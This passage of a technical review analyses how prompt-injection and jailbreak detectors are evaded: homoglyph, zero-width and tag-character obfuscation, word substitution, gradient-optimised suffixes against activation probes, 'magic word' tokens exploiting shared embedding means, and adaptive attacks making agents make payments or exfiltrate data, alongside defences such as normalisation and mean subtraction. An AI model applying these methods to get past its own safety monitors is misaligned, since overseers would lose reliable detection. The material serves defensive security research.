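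Research on how classifiers train makes this more plausible. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan et al., 2020) describes how a network's last-layer representations of each class gradually shrink towards a single point, while the class centres become equally distant from one another. This collapse makes the classes easier to separate. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) explains that the classifier then comes close to giving each input the label of the nearest class centre. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that the process begins before the network has learned its training data perfectly.

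Mashaido and Das's distances fit this pattern well, since the classes are tight and nearly equally far apart. The nearest-centre rule would misclassify an obfuscated prompt as clean if it lay among the clean prompts, about 25 units from its own class. This contradicts the claim that such prompts overlap with clean ones without causing errors.

This is an inference. The estimates of 3.8% and 2.8% differ by a percentage point, and some of the prompts in the clean cluster may have the right label. The classifier could also separate prompts that lie close together, especially if it has another layer after the embedding. Mashaido and Das don't report errors by class or say whether the accuracy and the distances come from the same prompts. They could settle the question by listing the predicted labels of the obfuscated prompts nearest to the clean ones.

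If these prompts are errors, the random obfuscation may have caused some of them. A program that applies each change at random will sometimes change very little. For instance, if it made each of four changes independently with a probability of 56%, it would leave about 3.7% of the sentences untouched. Mashaido and Das don't give the probabilities, so this is only a possible explanation.

They also claim that larger encoders have the same weakness, but they give the margin and the distances only for DistilBERT. For the two larger encoders, the evidence is two-dimensional plots in which some obfuscated prompts overlap with clean ones. Such plots discard most of the dimensions, and here too the overlap could reflect an error rate of a few percent.

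Mashaido and Das show that an encoder can reach 99% accuracy on template-made prompts while placing a few obfuscated prompts among the clean ones. If those placements are errors, they amount to an evasion rate of 3 to 4% for attacks that nobody tried to improve. The study can't show how vulnerable the encoder is to an attacker who does try, because it measured distances only among texts already generated, and such an attacker would search for new ones. Even a large margin in the sample would not have ruled out a closer text elsewhere. The attacker also doesn't need to get close to any clean prompt, only to cross the boundary where the detector's verdict changes.

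## Changing characters and words

An attacker can try to cross that boundary by changing a few characters or words in a known injection. The detector may then miss an instruction that the language model still follows, because the two systems convert the same string into numbers differently.

### One word in two alphabets

The gardening club's email contains the word "tomato". A computer stores each letter as a number from Unicode, the standard that covers nearly all writing systems, and the Latin letter a has the number 97. Many systems first normalise a text, replacing characters defined in Unicode as variants of one another with a single standard form. Normalisation does not change "tomato". The tokeniser, the program that splits a text into tokens, often has a single token for a common word like this, and the vector for that token reflects many training sentences about food and gardens.

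Suppose someone replaces the "a" in "tomato" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same (Unicode number 1072). Normalisation doesn't repair the word, because Unicode treats the two as separate letters. The tokeniser can no longer match the word to "tomato" in its vocabulary, and what it produces instead depends on its design.

BERT and DistilBERT use WordPiece tokenisers, which replace a whole word with one "unknown" token if they can't assemble it from their vocabulary. Many language models use byte-level byte-pair encoding, which can represent any string because it can fall back on the text's underlying bytes. It might turn the altered word into "tom", one or two tokens for the Cyrillic letter, and "to". *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of filters for image generators, examines look-alike characters that make a WordPiece filter lose a word while the generator's byte-level tokeniser keeps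 usable fragments of it. But BERT can sometimes partly reconstruct the missing word from the words around it.

Splitting a word into fragments causes a milder version of the problem. If a garbled "tomato" is split into pieces that include "tom" and "to", the vectors for those pieces come mostly from sentences containing the man's name and the preposition, so the later layers have to reconstruct the word from misleading pieces. If they fail, the embedding of the whole text changes, and so does the score. Garbling "tomato" alone makes little difference, but an attacker would alter the words that affect the score most.

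*Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) shows that changing how a string divides into tokens, without changing the string itself, can evade safety classifiers. An attacker who sends an email can't choose the division directly, but can force a new one by replacing a letter with a look-alike.

Inserting an invisible character into a word also changes its tokens. If a zero-width space follows the m in "tomato", the tokeniser processes "tom", the invisible character and "ato". In a simplified example in *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), two such characters turn a three-token command into five tokens, and a rule that looks for the original sequence no longer finds it.

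*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) measured how much character changes can harm a small encoder's accuracy. It tested Laya, a model that chooses one of several options for a text, such as the mood of a customer's message, and is not an injection detector. Adding a zero-width space after every character made one fine-tuned version get 72% of its previously correct answers wrong, even though the edit contained no instruction. Across different edits, the loss rose with the increase in the number of tokens. Laya and Prompt Guard both have a window of only 512 tokens, so a text that breaks into many pieces may no longer fit.

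More training on injections didn't protect the model against character changes. After Khan and P added 761 training examples with injected sentences, newly worded injections produced the attacker's chosen answer on 3.1% of texts, down from 36.3%. But soft hyphens, accents, Greek look-alikes and similar tricks made the model lose about 35% of its correct answers both before and after the added training. A model can evidently learn to ignore injected sentences and still fail on broken tokens.

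The language model behind the detector also starts from fragments, but it usually has many more layers and parameters, and its training data contain far more misspelt and oddly encoded text. It can often infer "tomato" from the plant sale in the same sentence. However, *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that swapped letters also lower language models' accuracy on maths problems and yes-or-no questions.

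### Six guardrails

*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tests both kinds of change on six guardrails, which are systems that check a language model's input and output. Four are fine-tuned encoders: two versions of Protect AI's detector, the first Prompt Guard, and a detector from Vijil that uses ModernBERT, the same family of encoders as Laya. The fifth, Nvidia's NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect, is a random forest trained on vectors from an existing embedding model, the combination that worked best for Ayub and Majumdar. The sixth, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, runs on Microsoft's servers and returns a verdict without a score.

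Hackett and colleagues used 476 injections from a public test set and 78 jailbreaks from a public collection as attack texts. They tested NeMo Guard only on the jailbreaks, and Protect AI's second version, which isn't trained on jailbreaks, only on the injections.

Of the twelve kinds of character change applied, some replace letters with digits, look-alike characters, accented letters or full-width letters. Others insert spaces or zero-width characters, reverse the text, turn it upside down or delete characters at random. Two hide the whole text in invisible characters, and one of these attaches the invisible characters to an emoji.

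To change words, Hackett and colleagues used eight published attack programs that work in two stages. A program first ranks the words of a prompt by their influence on the detector, for example by removing each word in turn and measuring how far the score falls. It then alters the highest-ranked words and checks the result, continuing until the text passes or the program runs out of options. Most of the programs substitute words of similar meaning, but at least two alter letters inside words. The programs need only the detector's scores, though an attacker who has its parameters could also use gradients. Hackett and colleagues assumed no limit on the number of queries.

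They count an attack as successful when a detector labels an altered prompt benign, so all their figures are evasion rates. The table gives averages over the twelve character changes and the eight word programs.

| Detector | Attack texts | Missed before any change | Evasion rate, character changes | Evasion rate, word changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | injections | 0.2% | 70.4% | 2.8% |
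| Vijil | injections | 0.9% | 88.0% | 14.8% |
| Protect AI v2 | injections | 15.8% | 20.3% | 67.9% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | injections | 41.1% | 72.0% | 62.9% |
| Protect AI v1 | injections | 61.7% | 77.3% | 95.2% |
| Prompt Guard | jailbreaks | 0% | 73.1% | 12.7% |
| Vijil | jailbreaks | 0% | 91.7% | 35.6% |
| Protect AI v1 | jailbreaks | 1.3% | 51.4% | 24.4% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | jailbreaks | 10.3% | 60.2% | 13.0% |
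| NeMo Guard | jailbreaks | 12.8% | 72.5% | 65.2% |

The detectors rank differently against character changes and word changes, so a buyer who saw only one of the two tests could choose the wrong product. On injections, Protect AI v2 held up best against character changes, and Prompt Guard did best against word changes. Vijil's detector came last against character changes but second against word changes.

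The third column matters because the evasion rates include prompts that a detector missed in their original form. Azure Prompt Shield already missed about 41% of the injections, so word changes added some 22 points, not 63. On jailbreaks they added fewer than three. (The injection baselines are approximate. Their decimals fit fractions of 650, the size of the set before Hackett and colleagues removed the jailbreaks from it.)

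Character changes seem to have added very little on average to the evasion rate against Protect AI v2, but the average is misleading because an attacker who knows the detector would not pick one of the twelve changes at random. Hiding text in an emoji evaded every detector every time. Hiding it in tag characters, the other invisible method, had an average evasion rate of 90.15% over the five detectors tested on injections, so the rate for Protect AI v2 was at least 51%. The other ten changes must then have averaged 9% or less against it. That is below its baseline of 15.8%, which suggests that visible disguises made some injections easier to detect, as in Shire and Kim's test of the same model. The comparison isn't certain, because jailbreaks in the larger set may account for many of the baseline misses.

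Prompt Guard's 2.8% should also be read with some caution, because Hackett and colleagues ran only attacks through the detectors and so give no false-positive rate. Synonyms seldom got a text past the first Prompt Guard, perhaps partly because it defines injection broadly.

NeMo Guard is the only one of the six detectors with frozen embeddings, and word changes to jailbreaks got past it nearly twice as often as past the next weakest detector. This is surprising because a synonym should barely move a general-purpose embedding. A possible explanation is that the decision trees in its random forest split texts at exact values of single numbers in the vector, so a small move can be enough to change the classification of a text near several of these splits. Having no gradient gave the random forest little protection, because the attack programs could work from its scores. The test covered 78 prompts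 and only one detector of this design, so it doesn't establish that frozen embeddings are weaker in general.

### Using an open detector against a closed one

Azure Prompt Shield gives no scores, so removing one word at a time seldom shows which words matter. Hackett and colleagues therefore used the open Protect AI v2 model to rank the words by importance, and used that ranking to choose which words to alter in the prompts they sent to Azure.

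On injections, this raised the evasion rate for seven of the eight programs. The average over all eight rose from 63.8% to 70.0%. The largest increase was from 61.3% to 71.6%, or 49 more of the 476 prompts.

The jailbreak results add little. Hackett and colleagues report improvements of up to 33%, but these are relative changes, and the 33% is a rise from 9 prompts to 12. No program gained more than three of the 78 prompts, and one lost two.

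Only knowledge of which words matter carried over from one detector to the other, so the attacker still needed Azure's verdict on each altered text. Hackett and colleagues didn't compare the ranking with a random one or one from an unrelated model. The gain might therefore come from a similarity between the two detectors, or any ranking that picks out the words that give commands in an injection might work as well. Either way, an operator who keeps a detector closed and hides its scores gets less protection than expected if the attacker can use a public detector for the same task.

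### Whether the altered prompts still worked

Hackett and colleagues placed the guardrails in front of GPT-4o-mini, but they report only the detectors' verdicts. They say they checked whether the altered prompts still worked but give no numbers, and they concede that the question needs more rigorous analysis.

In one of their own examples, a word-substitution program changed a request for "sensitive" information about a patient into a request for "specific" information. The detector passed the new text, which a chatbot could answer without doing anything wrong. Some of the evasions may therefore be texts that were no longer attacks and that the detector was right to pass.

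Evading the detector is weaker evidence of a successful attack when the text is hidden in invisible characters. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) notes that language models' tokenisers keep tag characters as distinct tokens. The hidden text therefore reaches the model, but the model has to decode it before it can follow it. An attack with a 100% evasion rate could have a much lower end-to-end success rate.

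Khan and P's results suggest that disguising command words can make an injection less effective. Newly worded injections made the released version of Laya produce the attacker's choice on 59.3% of the texts it otherwise got right, compared with 29.0% for injections with disguised command words. The comparison is rough because the wordings differ between the two groups, and a large language model would probably recover more of the disguised words than a small encoder does.

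### Successor detectors

Hackett and colleagues reported their techniques to the vendors between February 2024 and April 2025, and some of the detectors have changed since. The model card for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* lists a new way of tokenising text meant to resist manipulated spaces and fragmented tokens.

Shire and Kim came closest to a retest, covering three of the twelve kinds of change. In their test, the larger second-generation Prompt Guard caught only a slightly smaller share of obfuscated injections than of injections overall. This is consistent with better tokenisation, but it could also mean that the detector caught so few plain injections that obfuscation could not lower the rate much further.

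*WebAgentGuard* (2026) compared both generations of Prompt Guard on injections that target web-browsing AI agents and contain no altered characters. The first generation had an F1 score of 39.2% and the second 4.0%, and both had an accuracy close to 50%. The second generation's narrower definition of an attack probably explains much of the drop. The vendor's changes may well have closed the gap that Hackett and colleagues found, but an operator can't assume that a newer version detects more injections.

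### Undoing the changes

There is no legitimate reason for an email to contain a Cyrillic letter in the middle of "tomato", so a defender can try to undo changes like this before the detector processes the text, using a separate step for each kind of change.

The usual first step is normalisation. Unicode defines four forms of it, which *Data interference* (2025) summarises. NFKC, a common choice for security filters, merges letters with their accents and replaces "compatibility" variants, such as the full-width letters used in Chinese and Japanese typesetting, with their plain equivalents. It leaves Cyrillic look-alikes and zero-width spaces untouched. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), look-alikes had a 41% evasion rate against a detector of AI-written text both before and after NFKC.

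Replacing look-alike characters with the letters they imitate requires a table of such pairs. Shill and Nandi built one with 47 pairs for their nine detectors of machine-written text. With the thresholds unchanged, replacing the look-alikes restored detection to between 86% and 104% of its level on unaltered texts and caused no additional false positives.

Shill and Nandi also tried the full list of confusable characters that Unicode publishes, which has 1,861 entries for ordinary Latin letters and symbols. It replaced 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for the short table, but detection didn't improve and false positives rose for four of the nine detectors. The full list also changed 15% of the unaltered documents, while the short table changed 3%. The full list maps many characters to the same letter, so a capital I can come back as a lowercase l. The short table worked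 well partly because they had matched it to the substitutions in their data. It lacked the Cyrillic look-alike of the capital I, and an attacker who knew the table could look for more such gaps.

Removing invisible characters is the most reliable of the three steps. In Shill and Nandi's test, the full cleaning exactly restored 97% of the documents that contained zero-width characters, and every detector returned to its normal performance. The detector that had flagged nearly all human texts with such characters flagged 1.0% of them after cleaning.

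*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) tested injections in web pages that a language model retrieves to answer questions. Normalisation, which here included removing zero-width characters, also reduced end-to-end attack success, mainly for zero-width attacks, and added less than 0.5% to processing time. It could miss look-alike characters inside code blocks, because the system left those blocks unchanged.

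An operator should clean the text when the detector runs, but not necessarily when it is trained. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which also concerns AI-written text, found that cleaning at detection time was an effective defence. Cleaning the training data as well removed altered examples that the detector could have learned from.

### The cost to other languages

The same rules can damage harmless text. Every letter in the Russian word for wasp, "оса", has a Latin look-alike, so a simple table would turn it into the meaningless "oca". A more careful rule would replace look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets. This would repair "tomato" and leave "оса" unchanged, but it would miss an English word written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, as "peace" can be.

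The cleaning in *DeBERTa-ConPara* also strips accents and removes all of Unicode's formatting characters. That may suit a detector for English, but in French it would make "pêcher" (peach tree) identical to "pécher" (to sin). It would also remove the invisible characters that Persian spelling and some emoji require, and the marks that keep Hebrew or Arabic in the right order next to English.

One way to limit the harm is to clean only the detector's copy and pass the original to the language model. This keeps the reader's Persian intact, but it also keeps anything hidden in the original, and the two systems again work from different strings. If both receive the cleaned copy, hidden instructions are removed but the text is damaged. Which option is better depends on the languages in the inbox.

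Leaving unusual text unchanged can also lead a detector to flag benign requests. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a Russian and English guardrail with no normalisation step. The guardrail flagged 1.6% of ordinary benign requests in Russian, but 26.2% of benign requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout, a common mistake for people who switch between two alphabets. The false-positive rate was this high even though the training data included altered benign texts.

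### Changes with no original form

Some changes can't be safely reversed by a rule. In Hackett and colleagues' test, replacing letters with digits had an average evasion rate of 81.2% on injections. Changing every 0 to an o and every 1 to an l would repair these texts, but it would also corrupt prices, dates and telephone numbers.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* describes a spelling-correction program that found altered words with an F1 score of 0.77 to 0.81 and then tried to repair them. Across eight combinations of language model and task, the repairs never significantly improved accuracy, and in one case they significantly reduced it.

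A defender can also detect disguised text without restoring the original. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes counting the characters per token, since disguised text tends to break into many short tokens. This takes little compute, but it detects disguise, not instructions, and it could raise false alarms on languages that a tokeniser splits into short tokens.

Synonyms leave nothing to measure or repair, because the new words are as ordinary as the old ones. Shill and Nandi's cleaning restored none of the texts with substituted words. Normalisation and tables could therefore greatly reduce Prompt Guard's 70.4% evasion rate under character changes, but could do very little about Protect AI v2's 67.9% rate under word changes. A scan of the text also cannot find an instruction that the language model decodes only later, such as the encrypted prompts in SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI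 Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* from August 2026.

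## Text optimised against the embedding

The word-substitution programs work by trial and error, checking the detector's score after each edit. An attacker who has the detector's parameters can calculate which edits will lower the score. The attacker can also leave the injected instruction unchanged and add text solely to move the embedding.

### How gradients guide the search

A detector's decision boundary is the surface in embedding space that separates flagged texts from passed ones. For a logistic regression, this surface is flat, and with a threshold of 0.5 it is where the weighted sum w · e(x) + b equals zero. A text that scores 0.969 has a weighted sum of about 3.4, and one that scores 0.99994 has a sum of about 9.7, so the second is nearly three times as far from the boundary. The shortest path from a flagged text to the boundary is in the direction opposite to the weight vector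 w.

The attacker can change only the text, so the next step is to work out how the text affects the embedding. In an encoder or a probe, every operation between the token vectors and the score is differentiable, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the score with respect to each token's vector. This gradient gives the direction in which a small change to that vector would alter the score fastest.

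Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change them by small amounts. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), first developed to jailbreak language models, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens. It then runs the detector on the resulting texts, keeps the best one and repeats the process. The shortlist avoids testing most of the vocabulary, and running the detector catches replacements that the gradient misjudged.

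Attackers can still use gradients against a detector whose score s is close to 1. The sigmoid that converts the weighted sum into s is almost flat there, so the gradient of s nearly vanishes, but attackers can minimise −log(1 − s) instead. The slope of this loss with respect to the weighted sum is s, so it is steepest where the detector is most confident. *PIShield* (2025), which presents a linear classifier on a language model's activations, uses this loss to attack its own detector.

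### The mean that text embeddings share

Some embedding models have a direction that an attacker can exploit and can find without knowing the classifier. In *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that all the embeddings in the models they tested point partly the same way. Their average is therefore a long vector, whereas it would be close to zero if the embeddings pointed evenly in all directions. About 100 texts were enough to estimate the shared direction.

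A component shared by all embeddings makes unrelated texts look similar. Suppose the gardening club's email has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a bank statement has (0.8, 0, 0.6). The first number is the shared mean, and the other two are specific to each text. Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity is their dot product, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even though their specific parts have nothing in common. Subtracting the mean, (0.8, 0, 0), leaves (0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6), whose cosine similarity is 0.

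Real models come close to this example. The average similarity of unrelated texts was 0.71 in sentence-t5-base, 0.69 in e5-base-v2 and 0.36 in nomic-embed-text-v1. This average equals the squared length of the mean vector, so the lengths are about 0.84, 0.83 and 0.60. In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, a follow-up partly by the same researchers, Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) measured a length of 0.59 for the nomic model. They found only 0.19 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, one of the three models that Ayub and Majumdar tried, so a detector built on that model has little shared mean for an attacker to exploit.

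If the attacker adds text that moves the club's email to (0.96, 0.28, 0), its similarity to the bank statement rises from 0.64 to 0.77. The part that carries the email's own meaning shrinks from 0.6 to 0.28, so the classifier has less information to use. Liang and colleagues add that the classifier was trained on few texts in this region, so its classifications there are unreliable.

They looked for single tokens that have this effect on any text when appended, often several times. Trying all 32,100 tokens in the vocabulary of sentence-t5-base took 16 hours on an A100 data-centre GPU. A quicker method, which starts by comparing each token's embedding with the mean, found the same best tokens in 13 seconds, and a method using gradients took 72 seconds. The 13-second method needs only embeddings, which companies such as OpenAI return to any customer. Liang and colleagues suspect that the effective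 tokens are rare ones whose embeddings barely changed from their random starting values during training. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) describes a similar effect, in which certain tokens pull the similarity of two sentences towards the model's average similarity.

The pull is moderate, with the best token raising the average similarity from 0.71 to 0.79 in sentence-t5-base and from 0.69 to 0.71 in e5-base-v2. Liang and colleagues also prove that a token able to make all texts nearly identical would have to bring them close to the mean. At a similarity of 0.79, however, the proof guarantees a closeness to the mean of only 0.63. Ordinary texts already have a closeness of 0.84, so the evidence for the attack comes from the measurements rather than the proof.

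This attack is also limited against a drift detector such as ZEDD. In the example, even a text moved exactly onto the mean would have a similarity of only 0.8 to any ordinary text, which is a drift of 0.2. By comparison, two clean versions of the same email have a drift near 0.

Liang and colleagues tested how the tokens affected detection by training classifiers on frozen embeddings to recognise harmful requests and harmful answers. On sentence-t5-base, the tokens brought the AUC close to that of random guessing. Tokens found on one model also worked on others. With the most effective token from another model, the AUC of a logistic regression on harmful requests fell from 0.86 to 0.59 on gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, from 0.97 to 0.73 on SFR-Embedding-Mistral and from 0.95 to 0.63 on e5-mistral-7b-instruct. For harmful answers on gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, it fell from 0.82 to 0.33, which means that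 an altered harmful answer usually scores below a harmless one.

These classifiers detect harmful content rather than injections, and the gardening club's request for praise of tomatoes isn't harmful in that sense. A detector like Ayub and Majumdar's takes the same kind of vectors as input, so it may well share the weakness. But a fine-tuned encoder arranges its embeddings around the difference between injections and benign texts, and the mean of those embeddings may matter less. Liang and colleagues also show twelve successful attacks on commercial chatbots, but these are single cases without a success rate. The altered prompts often ask the chatbot to repeat a word many times, which could affect the language model as well as any filter in front of it.

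### Subtracting the mean

The correction that Liang and colleagues propose is the subtraction from the example, followed by scaling each vector back to length 1:

ẽ(x) = (e(x) − μ) / ‖e(x) − μ‖

Here μ is the mean embedding of a large set of texts. Applying the formula to the club's altered email, (0.96, 0.28, 0), gives about (0.50, 0.87, 0). The similarity to the bank statement drops from 0.77 back to 0, while the similarity to the club's unaltered email is still 0.87.

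The scaling matters as much as the subtraction. In a logistic regression, subtracting the same vector from every embedding changes only the constant b, which training would adjust anyway. When Ren and colleagues used subtraction without scaling on five models, average performance on ordinary tasks changed by no more than about 0.15 percentage points.

On sentence-t5-base, the full correction greatly reduced the AUC loss and in some cases removed it. It also raised the AUC on unaltered texts. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation, a common alternative, gave little protection. Ordinary texts vary little along the mean direction, so this division magnifies the movement that the added tokens cause.

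Liang and colleagues write that the correction can "eradicate the risk of the magic words we found", a claim limited to the tokens they tested, which were chosen for the uncorrected embeddings. The correction removes a shortcut that works on many texts and classifiers at once, but the corrected embedding is still a differentiable function of the text, so an attacker can compute gradients through the formula and look for another direction.

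This correction does almost no harm to performance in ordinary use. Ren and colleagues tested 38 embedding models with a variant that removes each embedding's whole component along the mean direction. (In the example, this would give the altered email exactly the same vector as the unaltered one.) Classification clearly improved for 29 models and clearly worsened for none, though the researchers had deliberately added models with long mean vectors, where they expected the largest gains. In a closer comparison of five models, average performance changed by between −0.05 and +0.69 percentage points. A more drastic correction that evens out the variation in all directions made all five worse, by 0.64 to 5.18 points. These tests did not measure resistance to an attacker.

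### One suffix against five probes

A probe on a language model's activations has no fixed weak direction of this kind, but an attacker with the parameters can compute gradients through the language model itself. Jahed and Alouani (2026), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections*, did this to probes of the TaskTracker type, which classify the change in activations when the model reads an outside text. They attached probes to five layers each of Phi-3 3.8B and Llama 3 8B. Before any attack, the probes performed as follows:

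| Layer | Recall, Phi-3 | False positives, Phi-3 | Recall, Llama 3 | False positives, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.3% | 28.4% | 64.8% | 33.0% |
| 7 | 98.5% | 2.6% | 83.5% | 7.2% |
| 15 | 99.5% | 21.6% | 96.7% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 99.9% | 19.6% | 97.9% | 5.1% |
| 31 | 99.4% | 6.9% | 94.6% | 8.7% |

The first probe is not much better than guessing. The others catch most injections, but several have false-positive rates far above what an operator could accept. The probe at layer 23 of Phi-3 flags almost one clean text in five.

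Jahed and Alouani adapted GCG to find a suffix, a string of tokens placed after the injected text. Each probe's contribution to the gradient at its own layer is its weight vector multiplied by the probability of injection it currently outputs, so a probe that still detects the injection has the most influence on the next change to the suffix. The contributions add up as the gradient passes back through the language model to the suffix. The search began with one injected text and added another each time the suffix worked on most of the current set. Usually within 100 to 120 rounds, this produced a suffix that an attacker can reuse on texts that weren't in the search.

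On 31,134 test injections, one suffix per language model got these results:

| Probes that pass the injection as benign | Evasion rate, Phi-3 | Evasion rate, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 93.91% | 99.63% |
| The last four | 95.28% | 99.63% |
| At least three of five | 99.79% | 99.99% |

Without a suffix, only 0.17% of the injections had passed all five Llama 3 probes. Adding probes at more layers gave little protection against the suffix, because all five read activations from the same forward pass and the attacker could optimise against them together. The suffix also worked across many user requests, so an attacker does not need to guess what the user will ask.

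### Whether the model still obeyed

These figures are evasion rates, although Jahed and Alouani call them attack success rates. They write in their abstract that the suffix preserves the injection's effect, but the loss they minimised includes only the errors of the five probes, not how the language model responds.

They checked the models' replies informally on a number of texts and give no counts. Llama 3 behaved much as it had without the suffix, always answering the user's request and sometimes carrying out the injected task. Phi-3 usually ignored the user's request and wrote about words from the suffix. In the one exchange they print, the user asks who arranged the founding of a school, and the injected instruction is to write a function that squares a number. Phi-3 answered the question and wrote the function when the suffix was absent. When the suffix was added, it didn't mention the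 school and explained how to write a squaring function for a database.

Jahed and Alouani argue that the attack can count as a success whenever the model abandons the user's task. That is fair if the attacker wants to disrupt the assistant. But an attacker who wants a specific result, such as praise for tomatoes or a copy of someone's chat history, gains nothing when the model produces unrelated text, such as a lecture on databases. The 93.91% for Phi-3 therefore probably overstates the danger of a targeted injection. For Llama 3, the end-to-end success rate may be close to the rate the same injections achieve without a detector, but nobody has measured it.

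In two other tests, the search also optimised for making the model obey the injection. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the layer at which a model's activations determine whether it follows an injection. In Qwen3-4B, replacing the activations at layer 24 with the average from runs in which the model hadn't followed the injection stopped about 90% of the injections that had succeeded. The researchers then optimised a suffix to mislead a probe at that layer while keeping the model compliant. This should be hard, since changing the activations enough to mislead the probe could also stop the model from complying. The probe's recall nevertheless fell from 100% to 47.5% at a false-positive rate of 5%, and they report that the model stayed compliant. Evidently, the direction the probe measures isn't the only one that affects the model's behaviour.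 The 52.5% evasion rate is still much lower than the rates Jahed and Alouani found when the search didn't require obedience.

*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more successful defence. Its detector measures how each of a model's attention heads divides its attention between the operator's instructions and the outside data. One probe estimates whether the data contain an injection, and a second estimates whether the model will follow it. The system blocks a text only if both probes flag it, so an attacker needs to evade just one. The end-to-end attack success rate was 0.6% for ordinary injections. It rose to 24% when GCG was used to optimise suffixes both to make Qwen3-8B obey and to lower the second probe's score. It was 0% in the other three conditions, which used GCG against the first probe and, against each probe in turn, a method that produces more fluent text.

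Each of these adaptive conditions had only 50 texts, on one model and one task, so 24% means 12 successes. The people who built the defence also ran the attacks. The same is true of *PIShield*, which reports that few attacks got past its probe even when the attacker had full access to it. A defender's own attack may fail because the search was too weak. Still, the two results are evidence against assuming that every probe will fail as badly as those in Jahed and Alouani's test.

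### Probes retrained on suffixes

Jahed and Alouani also tried to repair the probes, using Phi-3 only. One approach added artificial disturbances to the activations of injected texts and trained on the result. In the other, they generated many suffixes against the original probes, appended them at random to injected training texts, and trained new probes on the activations this produced. They then tested all the probes on ten suffixes that they had kept out of training. With a majority vote among the five probes, the results were:

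| Probes | Clean texts passed | Plain injections flagged | Injections with new suffixes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.32% | 99.74% | 0.1% to 1.6% |
| Trained on disturbed activations | 18.42% | 99.98% | 49.1% to 94.4% |
| Trained on suffixes | 85.25% | 99.47% | 98.8% to 100% |

The probes trained on suffixes still detect 79.8% to 99.4% of injections with new suffixes when all five must flag a text. The majority vote's false-positive rate rose from 5.7% to 14.8% after this training, although Jahed and Alouani write that the training maintains performance on clean texts. Much of the increase may come from the probe at layer 0, which flags 99.8% of clean texts after retraining, so a majority usually needs only two of the other four probes to flag a clean text.

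The ten suffixes were new to the retrained probes, but the same program had produced them against the original probes. An adaptive attacker would generate new suffixes against the retrained probes. Jahed and Alouani say they tried this from several starting points and found the retrained probes "extremely resistant", but they give no figures for the number of attempts, the computing time or the evasion rate.

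The probe at layer 0 makes even this report hard to interpret. Only 0.13% of clean texts pass all five retrained probes. If the fresh attack had to fool all five, as the original one did, it could have failed simply because almost no ordinary email passes them all. An attacker facing a majority vote would ignore the layer 0 probe and concentrate on three of the other four. Jahed and Alouani don't say whether the fresh attack had to fool all five probes or only a majority.

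### End-to-end attacks on agents

The clearest evidence on complete attacks comes from *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight defences on agents that read the output of software tools. Three are detectors: Protect AI's fine-tuned DeBERTa model; a language model asked whether the output contains an injection; and a perplexity filter, which looks for improbable strings of words. The other five add a warning to the agent's instructions, put delimiters around the tool output, repeat the user's request after the output, paraphrase the output, or give the agent extra training.

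The test used 100 injections. Half were meant to make the agent do something directly harmful, such as make a payment, and half to make it collect private data and send them to the attacker. An attack counted as successful only if the agent called the tools that the attacker wanted. All eight defences were tested on the Vicuna-7B agent, but only six on the Llama 3 8B agent, because the other two didn't suit its fixed format.

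For each injection and defence, Zhan and colleagues searched for an added string that served two purposes. Against the two detectors built on neural classifiers or language models, they combined two losses:

L = α · L(agent) + (1 − α) · L(detector)

The first loss term falls as the agent becomes more likely to begin the attacker's action, and the second falls as the detector becomes more likely to pass the text. α sets their relative weight. When the agent and the detector split text into different tokens, the program can't add the two gradients token by token, so it alternates between improving the string on the first term and on the second.

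After adaptation, end-to-end success was above 50% for every defence on both agents. These are the averages over the defences, calculated from the separate results for the two kinds of injection:

| Agent | Plain injections, no defence | Plain injections, with a defence | Adapted injections, with a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 56% | about 36% | about 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9% | about 4% | about 72% |

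Protect AI's detector flagged 61% of the plain injections, but 1% of those adapted for the Vicuna agent and 10% of those adapted for the Llama agent. For the same two agents, the language model used as a detector flagged 34% and 72% of injections before adaptation and about 0% after. Evading detection was easier than controlling the agent, and adapted attacks that failed usually did so because the agent didn't do what the attacker wanted. This happened most often in data thefts, which take two actions, because Zhan and colleagues had optimised the strings only for the first.

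The rise from 9% to about 72% on the Llama agent shows that the strings both defeated the defences and made the agent far more likely to follow injected instructions than it had been with no defence. Measuring what a detector still contributes therefore requires comparing optimised attacks on agents with and without it. Zhan and colleagues did this in a small extra test on AgentDojo, a benchmark with longer tasks. Optimised strings succeeded in 9 of 16 cases with no defence and in 5 of 16 with the language-model detector. With so few cases the difference could be chance, but an evadable detector may still make the attacker's task harder. The texts in AgentDojo are also almost four times as long on average, which Zhan and colleagues think made good strings harder to find.

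They didn't measure how often the defences interfered with harmless tasks, and they attacked each defence separately. Strings optimised against one of the stronger defences generally did much worse against another, so a combination might resist attacks better until someone optimises against it.

### Access and computing time

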